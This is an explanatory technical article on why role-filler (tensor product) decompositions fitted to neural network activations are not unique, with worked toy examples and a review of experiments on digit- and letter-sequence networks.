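# Non-identifiability of role-filler decompositions fitted to neural activations

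## Roles, fillers and how a decomposition is fitted

A neural network converts an input, such as a list of letters or a sentence, into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of entries long. Later parts of the network compute an output from these vectors, which are called activations. People can learn almost nothing from reading the raw numbers. A role-filler decomposition describes the activations more simply by approximating each vector as a sum of parts, one for each element of the input. Each part combines a *filler* (the element itself, such as the letter Q or the word "cats") with a *role* (the element's position, such as "second from the left" or "subject").

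Researchers fit such decompositions because neural networks do well in arithmetic, logic, programming and language, where older theories assumed symbols arranged in structures. A good fit would suggest that something like those structures exists inside the network. Some fits are extremely close, but it is unclear how much they prove, because several different decompositions can reproduce the same vectors. When the available observations cannot single one out, the decomposition is *non-identifiable*.

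### Why a plain sum loses word order

The simplest way to encode a sentence is to give each word its own vector and add the vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the example of "cats chase dogs". Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" gets the same vector, and no later part of the network can recover who is chasing whom. The same happens with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example from outside language, a scene encoded as the features red, green, apple and pear. It could contain a red apple and a green pear or a green apple and a red pear. Keeping track of which pieces of information belong together is called the binding problem, a term from neuroscience.

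One fix is to give every combination its own unrelated vector, one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. This *atomic pair code* preserves order, but it needs 156 vectors for 26 letters in six positions, and its vectors for Q in first place and Q in second place are unrelated. The alternative is *binding*, a general rule that combines any filler vector with any role vector, so 26 letter vectors and six position vectors are enough. McCoy and colleagues think large language models are unlikely to rely on atomic pairs because there are so many combinations of word and position. This argument has some force for language, but much less for a small network that only reads six letters.

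### Tensor product representations

The binding rule discussed here comes from *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), which proposed it as a way for networks to represent strings and trees. The rule binds a filler vector f to a role vector r by taking their *outer product* f rᵀ, the matrix of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. A *tensor product representation* (TPR) of a structure is the sum of these matrices over all its filler-role pairs.

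For example, suppose "cats" has the vector (2, 1) and "dogs" has the vector (1, 3). We leave out the verb, which has the same position in both sentences. The sum of the two word vectors is (3, 4) whichever animal does the chasing. Suppose also that the subject role has the vector (1, 1) and the object role has the vector (0, 1). The table lists each matrix's top row, then its bottom row.

| Sentence | Subject part | Object part | Sum |
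|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 3) | (2, 3), (1, 4) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (0, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 3), (3, 4) |

The right-hand column of both summed matrices is (3, 4), the same as the earlier plain sum. The left-hand columns differ, which distinguishes the two sentences.

Recovering a filler is called *unbinding*. It uses an unbinding vector whose dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) is 1 with the wanted role vector and 0 with every other role vector. The unbinding vector for the subject role is (1, 0), and multiplying the first summed matrix by it gives (2, 1), which is "cats". The one for the object role is (−1, 1), which gives (−2 + 3, −1 + 4) = (1, 3), or "dogs". Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) describe a general method in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*. The role vectors form the columns of a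 matrix, and the rows of its inverse are the unbinding vectors.

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. He also calculated the error that results from a shortcut, which is to unbind with the role vector itself. In the example, multiplying the first matrix by the subject role (1, 1) gives (5, 5), which is two parts "cats" and one part "dogs". Smolensky calls the unwanted "dogs" part *intrusion*, and it disappears only if the role vectors are at right angles to one another. Linear independence also requires long enough vectors, since six independent role vectors need at least six entries each.

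### The fitted form

Smolensky's proposal was about how one could build a representation. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, turned it into a method of analysis: take a trained network that nobody designed to use TPRs, and search for filler and role vectors whose TPRs come close to its activations. In its current form the approximation is

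E = W vec(Σ fᵢ rᵢᵀ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors of the i-th element, vec arranges the entries of the summed matrix in one column, W is a weight matrix, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Multiplying by W and adding b is an *affine map*, which Smolensky's original definition does not include.

McCoy and colleagues give two reasons for adding the affine map in their 2026 paper. First, without the map, the length of the network's vectors would have to equal the length of the filler vectors times the length of the role vectors. If the network used 127 entries, a prime number, either the fillers or the roles would have to be single numbers. Second, a network could hold the same structure in different coordinates. For example, a code with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3 might write the pair CA as (3, 1). If the whole space is then rotated, stretched and shifted,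 the numbers become hard to read, but the geometric arrangement of the pairs survives. The paper compares this to measuring height in feet or in metres. A successful fit therefore means that the activations match a TPR up to an affine map, which is a weaker claim than that they are a TPR. The map also adds freedom to the fit, which causes some of the ambiguity.

### DISCOVER, step by step

The fitting method is called DISCOVER. The fitted model's original name was Tensor Product Decomposition Network, and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call it a Tensor Product Encoder. The running example in the 2026 DISCOVER paper is a small recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and reverses it, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 entries, and its decoder produces the reversed list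 from that vector alone. All ten trained copies of the network reversed every list in a test set held out from training. The vector must therefore hold both the letters and their order, and the open question is how it represents them.

The researcher first freezes the weights of this network, the *target model*, and then picks a *role scheme*, a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input. The scheme is the researcher's hypothesis, although a later variant of the method learns the roles itself. For each training list, the fitted model computes a vector from the formula above. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimise the mean squared error between that vector and the one the encoder produces.

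The last step is a test on held-out lists. The researcher gives the decoder the fitted vector instead of the encoder's vector, without retraining the decoder, and checks the output. *Substitution accuracy* is the share of test lists for which the decoder still produces the right output. For the letter lists, the whole sequence has to be correct. The 2026 DISCOVER paper calls the same measure approximation accuracy.

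Substitution accuracy shows whether a decoder's output depends on the variation a fit misses, which the error of the fit alone does not. Zhang and McCoy report both measures for six kinds of small recurrent network that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. Average substitution accuracy was 99.97%, while R², the share of the variation in the activations that the fit accounts for, was 0.9385. The fitted vectors missed about 6% of the variation, but the decoders' output hardly ever depended on it. Substitution accuracy therefore covers only the part of the vector that affects behaviour on the inputs tested.

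Substitution accuracy also shows how much the extra linear map contributes. In the 2018 paper, McCoy and colleagues approximated a digit-reversing network with and without this map, for twelve combinations of filler and role vector lengths. Without the map, accuracy never rose above 0.001. With it, accuracy reached 0.99 when the role vectors had six entries, and fell to 0.67 with five and 0.14 with three. The lists had at most six digits, so a network that counts positions from the right needs six roles, and six role vectors can be linearly independent only if they have at least six entries.

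### Five role schemes

The role scheme determines which positions in two different lists count as the same. The table shows five schemes that McCoy and colleagues compared in 2026, applied to the list Q M Z C. The last column gives the number of roles each scheme needs for lists of up to six letters.

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
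| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last | third-to-last | second-to-last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | #_M | Q_Z | M_C | Z_# | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters on each side, so (1, 2) means one letter to the left and two to the right. Wickelroles identify a position by its two neighbours, with # marking the edge of the list. They are named after Wayne Wickelgren, who described such a code in 1969. Neighbours do not always determine the sequence, since, as Smolensky points out, the strings aaa and aaaa contain the same set of neighbour-based pairs. The bag-of-words scheme gives every element the same role, which brings back the plain sum, so different orders of the same elements get the same representation. It serves as the null hypothesis that the network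 records which elements are present but not their arrangement.

Each scheme implies certain equalities among the activations. With left-to-right roles, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z, because Q in first place and S in second place both cancel. With right-to-left roles, S still cancels, since it is last in both Q S and V S, but Q does not, since it is third-to-last in Q M Z and second-to-last in Q S. The equality therefore need not hold. A good fit is informative because a network's activations need not satisfy either scheme's equalities, and a fit with the wrong scheme often fails.

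### What identifiability means

In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions together leave only one possible value for its parameters. Suppose a café's receipts show only totals, and every customer buys two coffees and one cake for 10 euros. We then know the total price of this order but not the price of each item. A coffee might cost 3 euros and a cake 4, or a coffee 4 and a cake 2, and more receipts for the same order would not tell us which. A receipt for one coffee and one cake at 7 euros would show that a coffee costs 3 euros and a cake 4.

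Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They tested networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They asked separately *what* algorithm a network carries out and *where* in the network that algorithm sits, and found that neither answer was unique, even among candidates with perfect scores. These were toy networks, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the same concern to groups of neurons in pre-trained language models.

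### Four questions about a good fit

For role-filler decompositions, "is it identifiable?" breaks up into four questions. They can have different answers for the same network.

1. *Which vectors?* A fit returns a particular vector for Q and a particular vector for "second from the left". Other filler and role vectors might give the same sums. As with the café's usual order, a combined quantity could be better determined than its factors, and the natural candidate is the *pair vector*, the total amount that one filler in one role adds to the activation.

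2. *Which role scheme?* Two schemes can both score well on the same network, and a richer scheme can imitate a poorer one. McCoy and colleagues are open about this in 2026. Their aim was to show that some TPR fits closely, and they did not try to establish which TPR the network has.

3. *Is there binding at all?* The fitted model always contains an outer product. The network may not contain anything that corresponds to it, because with enough freedom in W the fit can store an unrelated vector for each pair. High substitution accuracy is then compatible with an atomic pair code.

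4. *Does the network use the structure?* In the list-reversing example the decoder is part of the target model, so substitution shows that the fitted vectors work as replacements for whole activations. Whether the decoder responds to each letter and its position separately remains open. If the researcher has instead trained a new decoder to read the activations, a good score does not even show that the network itself ever reads them that way. *Constituent surgery* tests use more directly, by subtracting one pair vector from a real activation, adding another, and observing whether the network's output changes accordingly.

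## How one set of vectors admits many decompositions

A tiny example encoder reads two-letter lists of As and Bs. It maps A to 1 and B to 2, then outputs the two numbers in order.

| List | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |

One exact decomposition follows the recipe. The filler vectors are (1) for A and (2) for B, and the role vectors are (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second place. W is the identity matrix, and b is (0, 0). For AB the sum is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2). The pair vectors for first place are (1, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B, and those for second place are (0, 1) for A and (0, 2) for B.

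A researcher who sees only the four activations cannot recover this decomposition, because many other decompositions reproduce them exactly. The alternatives below have no approximation error, so longer training or a better optimiser would not rule them out.

### Changing the coordinates of fillers and roles

Another decomposition keeps the two filler vectors and the role vector for first place, but changes the role vector for second place from (0, 1) to (1, 0.1). The sum for AB becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0.1) = (3, 0.2), and the sum for BA becomes (3, 0.1). These sums differ from the encoder's vectors, but the fit can also change W to correct them. If W maps (x, y) to (x − 10y, 10y), then (3, 0.2) becomes (1, 2) and (3, 0.1) becomes (2, 1), which are the encoder's vectors for AB and BA. The same W also gives the encoder's vectors for AA and BB.

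In the original fit, the two role vectors are at right angles and about 1.41 apart. In the new one, they are almost parallel and only 0.1 apart. Both fits give the same activations, so comparing the role vectors in either fit doesn't show whether the network treats the two positions as unrelated or hardly distinguishes them.

The same trick works in general. Replace every filler vector f by Mf and every role vector r by Nr, where M and N are invertible matrices. The outer product f rᵀ turns into M f rᵀ Nᵀ, and a new weight matrix can undo this change before it does the work of the old one:

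W′ = W (N⁻¹ ⊗ M⁻¹)

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, the matrix that contains every product of an entry of N⁻¹ with an entry of M⁻¹. With W′ in place of W, the new factors give exactly the same pair vectors as before.

If the role vectors are linearly independent, a suitable N turns them into any other independent set of the same size. A researcher could put the vector for "first" close to "sixth" and far from "second" without changing any fitted activation. Distances and angles between fitted role vectors, or between fitted filler vectors, therefore mean nothing by themselves. Multiplying by N does preserve linear relations, so if the vector for "third" lies halfway between those for "second" and "fourth", it stays halfway between them. But the researcher's settings can force such relations. In their 2026 letter experiments, McCoy and colleagues gave role vectors 20 entries, so the six left-to-right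 roles could be linearly independent but the 21 bidirectional roles could not.

The weight matrix W adds further freedom when it discards information. In those experiments, W had to compress a summed matrix of 400 entries into an activation of 64. Zhang and McCoy tested a case with 400 entries on both sides, where W did not need to compress. Many of its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, were still close to zero. If a change to the fillers and roles moves the sum only along the directions with near-zero singular values, the fitted activation hardly changes. Zhang and McCoy found that inverting W recovered the summed matrix from the fitted vectors but not from the network's own activations, although the two were closely correlated. They had to use a regularised inverse, which damps the directions that W nearly erases.

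Training returns one particular set of vectors, but the training procedure can determine which one. In some of their 2026 fits, McCoy and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the filler and role vectors, which encourages the fit to leave some entries unused. Because the penalty does not cover W, dividing every filler vector by ten and multiplying W by ten lowers the penalty and leaves every fitted activation unchanged. The penalty has practical uses, but the small vectors it favors are not evidence about the network's own vectors.

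### Tucker decompositions and Kruskal's condition

This ambiguity is well known in the mathematics of multi-way tables. The pair vectors form a table with three directions: one for the filler, one for the role and one for the entry of the activation. In the toy encoder it is a 2 × 2 × 2 table. The fit writes the table as

T(f, r, k) = Σ W(k; a, c) f(a) r(c)

Here T(f, r, k) is the k-th entry of the pair vector, f(a) and r(c) are entries of the filler and role vectors, and the sum runs over all combinations of a and c. This is a form of Tucker decomposition. A Tucker decomposition has a matrix of factors for each direction and a *core*, whose entries set how strongly each combination of factors contributes. W is the core with the third direction's factors already multiplied in. Because the core may contain any numbers, it can always compensate for an invertible change to the factors, so Tucker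 factors are never unique without further restrictions.

A *canonical polyadic decomposition* is more restrictive:

T(f, r, k) = Σ f(s) r(s) W(k, s)

The sum now runs over the single index s, so each entry of a filler vector multiplies only the matching entry of a role vector. A general M or N would mix the entries and create products such as f(1) r(2), which this form cannot include.

Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 a sufficient condition for the factors of such a decomposition to be unique, apart from their order and scale. The condition uses the *k-rank* of a matrix, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. For S terms, the factors are unique whenever the k-ranks of the three factor matrices add up to at least 2S + 2.

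A small change to the toy encoder makes it meet the condition. Suppose B counts as 2 in first place and as 3 in second place. Two terms reproduce this encoder, with filler vectors (1, 1) for A and (2, 3) for B. The filler matrix has columns (1, 2) and (1, 3), which are independent, so its k-rank is 2. The other two matrices also have k-rank 2, so the total is 6, the minimum the condition requires for two terms. In the original toy, B counts as 2 in both places, so both filler columns are (1, 2) and the filler matrix's k-rank drops to 1. The total is then 5, and the factors are in fact not unique.

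Kruskal's theorem does not guarantee unique factors for DISCOVER's fits, because they have a full core. A researcher could impose the restricted form, in which only matching entries multiply, and would then get unique factors for the modified toy encoder. But that uniqueness would depend on the restriction, and an unrestricted Tucker fit would reproduce the same table with different factors.

### Moving a constant between the pairs and the bias

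Coordinate changes preserve the pair vectors, but a fit still does not identify those vectors when every role always has a filler. In the original toy encoder, we can subtract 1 from both filler vectors, so that A becomes 0 and B becomes 1, and set b to (1, 1). For AB, the fit then gives 0 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2), and it also gives the correct vectors for the other three lists.

| | A first | B first | A second | B second | b |
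|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Shifted fit | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The original and shifted fits describe the same encoder. In the original fit, A adds half as much to the first entry of the activation as B does. In the shifted fit, A adds nothing to the activation wherever A occurs.

For each role r, one can add any vector t(r) to the pair vectors of all fillers in that role. Subtracting the sum of the t(r) over all roles from b then leaves every fitted activation unchanged, because each list contains exactly one filler per role. The fitted form can express these shifts if the role vectors are independent and each filler vector has a spare entry that is always 1, since W can use that entry to add t(r) whenever role r occurs.

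If the data contain every combination of fillers, these shifts are the only freedom that the pair vectors have. The lists AA and BA, for example, differ only in first place, so in any exact fit, subtracting the activation for AA from the one for BA leaves the pair vector for B in first place minus the one for A in first place. Any two exact fits therefore agree on this difference, so their pair vectors for first place can differ only by a constant that is the same for all fillers. The data cannot determine this constant because every list has a filler in every place.

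### Finer role schemes can copy coarser ones

The role scheme is also ambiguous. If the toy encoder also reads single letters and writes a 0 for the missing second letter, A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (2, 0). Left-to-right roles with the original vectors still fit perfectly.

Bidirectional roles fit just as well as left-to-right roles. For lists of one or two letters, there are three bidirectional roles: (0, 0) for a letter on its own, (0, 1) for the first of two letters, and (1, 0) for the second. If (0, 0) and (0, 1) both get the left-to-right fit's vector for first place, and (1, 0) gets its vector for second place, the bidirectional fit computes exactly the same activations as the left-to-right fit. It has separate roles for a lone letter and the first of two letters, but both roles have the same vector.

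The same copying works whenever the finer role determines the coarser one. A bidirectional role determines the left-to-right position, the right-to-left position and the single role of the bag-of-words scheme. Wickelroles are far more numerous than left-to-right roles but do not refine them, because a letter can have the same two neighbours at different positions in a list.

When bidirectional roles fit a network, the network may encode both positions or only one. McCoy and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy, which is to simplify a successful fit until any further simplification would reduce its accuracy. In the toy encoder, a researcher could force (0, 0) and (0, 1) to share a vector, and the fit would still be perfect. McCoy and colleagues did not carry out this simplification. The same caution applies to their work on GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They assumed the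 same roles and fillers at all 25 layers they fitted, and note that different layers may encode different parts of what this shared hypothesis allows.

The copying argument shows only that some setting of the finer scheme matches the coarser one on training error. Training may not find that setting, and the argument does not cover substitution accuracy on new lists, which the fit does not directly optimise.

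### Different names for the same roles

Role schemes can also coincide. If every list has two letters, the first letter is always the second-to-last and the second is always the last. Left-to-right, right-to-left and bidirectional roles then differ only in name, and no analysis of two-letter lists can distinguish them.

Including single-letter strings distinguishes left-to-right roles from right-to-left roles. Changing A to B changes the toy encoder's vector from (1, 0) to (2, 0), a difference of (1, 0). Changing AA to AB changes it from (1, 1) to (1, 2), a difference of (0, 1). Under right-to-left roles, both edits replace A with B in the role "last", so the differences would have to be equal. Since they aren't, right-to-left roles don't fit the vectors. Left-to-right roles do, because the edits change letters in different roles, first and second, and the differences need not match.

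Zhang and McCoy obtained near-perfect fits for small recurrent networks on sequences of exactly six symbols. They used left-to-right roles for all of these networks, including the ones that reverse their input. McCoy and colleagues used lists of one to six letters and found that left-to-right roles fit a list-reversing network poorly. The two results are compatible because, when every sequence has six symbols, left-to-right and right-to-left roles differ only in their labels. The good fit is therefore no evidence that reversing networks encode positions from the left.

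Sentence templates can also make different role schemes fit equally well. In every sentence of the form "The SUBJECT VERBED the OBJECT", such as "The spy helped the poet", the subject is the second word from the left and the fourth from the right. Schemes based on grammar and word order then make identical predictions. The grammatical scheme has no roles for the two occurrences of "the", but these never change, so the constant vector b can include their contribution. A perfect fit with the roles subject, verb and object therefore does not show that a language model represents grammar.

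If some words appear only in certain roles, even the number of roles can be undetermined. In these sentences, a verb never appears as a subject or an object, so it could share the subject's role vector without confusion, provided the filler vectors have enough spare entries for W to act differently on verbs and nouns.

A researcher who wants to find the right scheme therefore needs varied inputs. For this purpose, McCoy and colleagues used sentences that could contain subordinate clauses or passive verbs. They returned to rigid templates when they wanted to test a fit on combinations of word and role missing from its training data, because they had to be sure that the combinations really were absent. Suppose a researcher removes every sentence with "doctor" as its subject. In varied sentences, "doctor" may still appear at the same distance from the start in some other grammatical role. If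 the network partly encodes word order, the fit then gets indirect information about the missing combination. A rigid template prevents this, because removing a word from one role removes it from the corresponding role in every reasonable scheme. However, the test then cannot show which of those schemes the network follows.

### Different binding operations

The outer product is one of many proposed ways to bind vectors, which are often grouped under the name *vector-symbolic architectures*. Two other common operations give a result no longer than the vectors they combine. The *elementwise product* of (a, b) and (c, d) is (ac, bd). Their *circular convolution* is (ac + bd, ad + bc), and for longer vectors each entry is likewise a sum of products, with indices that wrap around.

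The outer product of the two vectors has the rows (ac, ad) and (bc, bd). The elementwise product keeps two of these four entries, and circular convolution adds the four in twos. Both are linear operations on the outer product, so W can carry them out. W can also carry out any other rule whose outputs are weighted sums of products of one filler entry and one role entry. The sum over role-filler pairs is linear too, so W can be applied once after the sum instead of separately to each pair.

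All three operations reproduce the toy encoder exactly, with W leaving their results unchanged:

| Operation | A | B | First | Second | B in second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Elementwise product | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Circular convolution | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major vector-symbolic architectures are special cases of a TPR followed by an affine map. They name Tony Plate's Holographic Reduced Representations (which use circular convolution), Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute and Pentti Kanerva's Binary Spatter Codes. Binary Spatter Codes bind strings of zeros and ones by comparing them bit by bit, which becomes an elementwise product when 0 and 1 are rewritten as 1 and −1. But they usually combine several pairs by majority vote, which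 is not a sum, and in that case the affine form covers only the steps before the vote.

DISCOVER can therefore succeed on a network that uses any of these codes, so its success does not show which one the network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their hypothesis concerns the operations the codes share, binding by multiplication and combining by addition.

In their 2018 paper, McCoy and colleagues fitted decompositions to their digit-reversing network using each binding operation, with filler and role vectors of either 20 or 60 entries. The table gives the substitution accuracy for the two schemes that suit this network and the approximate number of parameters in each fit.

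| Operation | Entries | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer product | 20 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 24,000 |
| Outer product | 60 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 217,000 |
| Elementwise product | 20 | 0.617 | 0.386 | 1,500 |
| Elementwise product | 60 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 4,600 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 0.964 | 0.066 | 4,600 |

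The outer product scores clearly higher than the elementwise product at 20 entries, but at 60 entries the elementwise product does equally well with about a fifth of the parameters of the smaller outer-product fit. The elementwise product probably scores low at 20 entries because it lets the fitted activations vary in at most 20 directions, while ten digits in six positions could use up to 60. These scores are therefore no evidence that the network's own code uses outer products. The elementwise fit also has the restricted form that Kruskal's theorem covers, but its factors do not meet the theorem's condition. With 60 terms, the k-ranks would have to add up to at least 122, but with ten digits, six right-to-left roles and 60 activation entries they can reach at most 76.

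In the last row of the table, training missed a solution that exists. With 60 entries, circular convolution reached 0.964 with right-to-left roles but only 0.066 with bidirectional ones. The bidirectional fit could have matched the right-to-left fit by giving the same vector to all roles with the same number of digits to their right. A low score may therefore come from the optimiser, which makes it weaker evidence against a role scheme.

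### Token plus position

In one common situation, a decomposition can fit well without the network multiplying any vectors. Suppose an activation holds a single letter and its position, and the network adds a vector for the letter to a vector for the position. The letter vectors are (1, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B, and the position vectors are (0, 1) for first place and (0, 2) for second place. B in second place then has the activation (2, 2).

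A TPR can reproduce this sum with the filler vectors (1, 1) for A and (2, 1) for B, and the role vectors (1, 1) for first place and (2, 1) for second place. The outer product for B in second place has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Because the second entry of every vector is 1, the top right entry of the product is the letter's number and the bottom left entry is the position's number. W copies these two entries and gives (2, 2). It does not use the 4 in the top left, the only entry that multiplies the letter's number by the position's number.

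This stops working when one activation has to represent two letters. The contributions for AB add up to (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 3), and those for BA also add up to (3, 3), so the two orders can't be told apart, which is the binding problem again.

The distinction matters for one of the architectures in the 2026 letter experiments. A standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, produces a separate vector for every letter, and McCoy and colleagues fitted each of these vectors with a single role-filler pair. The first layer's input in this Transformer is a letter vector plus a position vector. Later layers may transform that sum in complicated ways, but a close fit to their output is no evidence of multiplicative binding. An additive code would also extend smoothly to letter-position combinations that the fit had never seen, so success on new combinations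 would not show which kind of code the model uses. McCoy and colleagues recognised that single-letter vectors might be uninformative and built a *bottleneck Transformer*, whose decoder can read only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

### Edits on which equivalent fits agree

Fits that differ only by coordinate changes and by shifts between the pairs and the bias give the same results for the most common interventions, even though their parts differ.

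Suppose constituent surgery replaces A with B in first place. Under the original fit of the toy encoder, this subtracts (1, 0) and adds (2, 0), a net change of (1, 0). Under the shifted fit, it subtracts (0, 0) and adds (1, 0), which gives the same net change. The fit with nearly parallel role vectors also gives this change, because its pair vectors are the same as in the original fit. In general, a replacement subtracts one pair vector and adds another for the same role, so the shift t(r) cancels.

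The two fits also agree on the effect of swapping the letters of AB. The original fit subtracts (1, 0) and (0, 2) and adds (2, 0) and (0, 1), for a total of (1, −1). The shifted fit subtracts (0, 0) and (0, 1) and adds (1, 0) and (0, 0), which also totals (1, −1). Every shift cancels because each role loses one filler and gains another.

Zhang and McCoy use this cancellation to explain analogies between activations. The vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, should be close to the vector for 2 5 7. They used the fitted fillers and roles to calculate offsets such as the one between 3 1 0 and 3 5 0, without running the network on those sequences. These offsets led to the correct fourth vector at least as often as offsets between the network's own activations did. The result supports the additive structure, but it gives no reason to prefer one equivalent fit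 over another, because they all predict the same offsets.

The fits agree on these edits because each edit produces the activation of another ordinary input. Turning AB into BA, for example, should give the vector that the encoder produces for BA, and any exact fit has to match that vector. When the network's output changes as expected after such an edit, the fit has correctly predicted the effect of a different input, but the result doesn't narrow down the choice of role and filler vectors.

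Two fits that agree on all the data can disagree about an edit that changes which roles have fillers. Suppose the researcher has seen only two-letter lists and wants to delete the B from AB. The original fit subtracts (0, 2) from (1, 2) and gets (1, 0), which is the encoder's vector for a lone A. The shifted fit subtracts (0, 1) and gets (1, 1), which is the vector for AA.

We can choose between them if the data include one-letter lists. The vector for AB minus the vector for A is (0, 2), so this must be the pair vector for B in second place. The pair vectors for first place are still not determined. Every list has a letter in first place, so we can add a constant vector to each of them and subtract it from b without changing the vector for any list.

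More generally, a shift is compatible with the data only if the vectors t(r) have the same sum for every combination of occupied roles in the data. Exact fits therefore agree on an edit if the data include the combinations of occupied roles both before and after it. Replacements and swaps always meet this condition because they leave the combination unchanged.

Moving a filler to an empty role often gives different results under decompositions that fit the activations equally well. Suppose a researcher fits a decomposition to activations from sentences that have either two adjectives, one for the subject and one for the object, or none. Adding any vector s to all the subject-adjective pair vectors and subtracting it from all the object-adjective ones leaves every fitted activation the same. The researcher then edits the activation for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to move "polite"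 to the subject, subtracting its object-adjective vector and adding its subject-adjective vector. The results with the original and shifted vectors differ by 2s. Including sentences with only one adjective in the fit would remove this disagreement, because adding or subtracting s would change their fitted activations.

The edits by McCoy and colleagues follow this division. When they edited lists and simple sentences in several language models, they used only five-word lists and one fixed two-clause template, and they only replaced words. For GPT-OSS, they also moved adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses between subject and object, having fitted the decomposition to sentences in which each of these modifiers was optional.

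## Digit and letter sequences: comparing rival role schemes

We knew the two-letter toy encoder's code, so we could check by hand which role schemes reproduced it. Researchers don't know a trained network's code in advance, and their fits are only approximate, so they have to compare schemes by their scores. McCoy and colleagues made the first such comparison in their 2018 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, using networks that processed short lists of digits.

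### The digit experiment

The dataset contained 50,000 different lists of one to six digits, with an average length of 5.2, and 5,000 of them were kept for the final test. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that learns how much of its previous vector to keep at each step. The encoder passed a vector with 60 entries to the decoder.

The encoders came in three designs, and the decoders had corresponding ones. A *one-way* encoder reads the list from left to right. A *two-way* encoder (usually called bidirectional, which is also the name of a role scheme) joins a left-to-right reader to a right-to-left reader, each with 30 of the 60 entries. A *tree* encoder merges digits in pairs, following a tree supplied with the list. McCoy and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights, and the scores below are averages over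 the five.

They compared the five schemes described earlier and a sixth, *tree positions*. A fixed rule builds the tree by repeatedly joining the smallest digit, leaving aside the last one, to its right-hand neighbour, which then stands for the pair. In 5 2 3 9, the rule joins 2 to 3, then that pair to 9, and finally 5 to the rest. The role of the digit 2 is the path to it from the top of the tree (right, left, left).

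McCoy and colleagues expected each network's roles to match its design. The tree network met this expectation. After it learned to copy lists, tree positions reached a substitution accuracy of 0.958, and no other scheme exceeded 0.095.

### Scores by task

They also varied the task for the one-way network. *Interleaving* means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends, so that 4 3 6 5 1 3 becomes 4 3 3 1 6 5. *Sorting* means putting the digits in ascending order. The networks themselves had accuracies of at least 0.999 on all four tasks. The table gives the substitution accuracy of each scheme.

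| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reversal | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Right-to-left roles score only 0.11 on the copying network. Poor training of the fit is unlikely to explain this, because a fit with the same settings and number of roles scores 0.99 on the reversal network. The copying network's vectors therefore do not follow right-to-left roles, at least not in any form that its decoder can read.

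The high scores are harder to interpret. Bidirectional roles can reproduce left-to-right roles, so they should do at least as well on any network. On the copying network they score 0.12 higher, which suggests that the network encodes slightly more than left-to-right position. McCoy and colleagues call this network's roles *mildly bidirectional*. Merging all the bidirectional roles for third place, whether the list has four, five or six digits, would lower accuracy only slightly.

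Each bidirectional role corresponds to exactly one combination of position from the left and list length. For example, a digit with one digit to its left and two to its right is the second digit in a list of four. The same 21 roles would therefore describe a network that counts from both ends or one that counts from the left but stores digits differently in longer lists. The second description is plausible for a one-way GRU, which updates its whole vector every time it reads another digit.

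### Sorting leaves the scheme undecided

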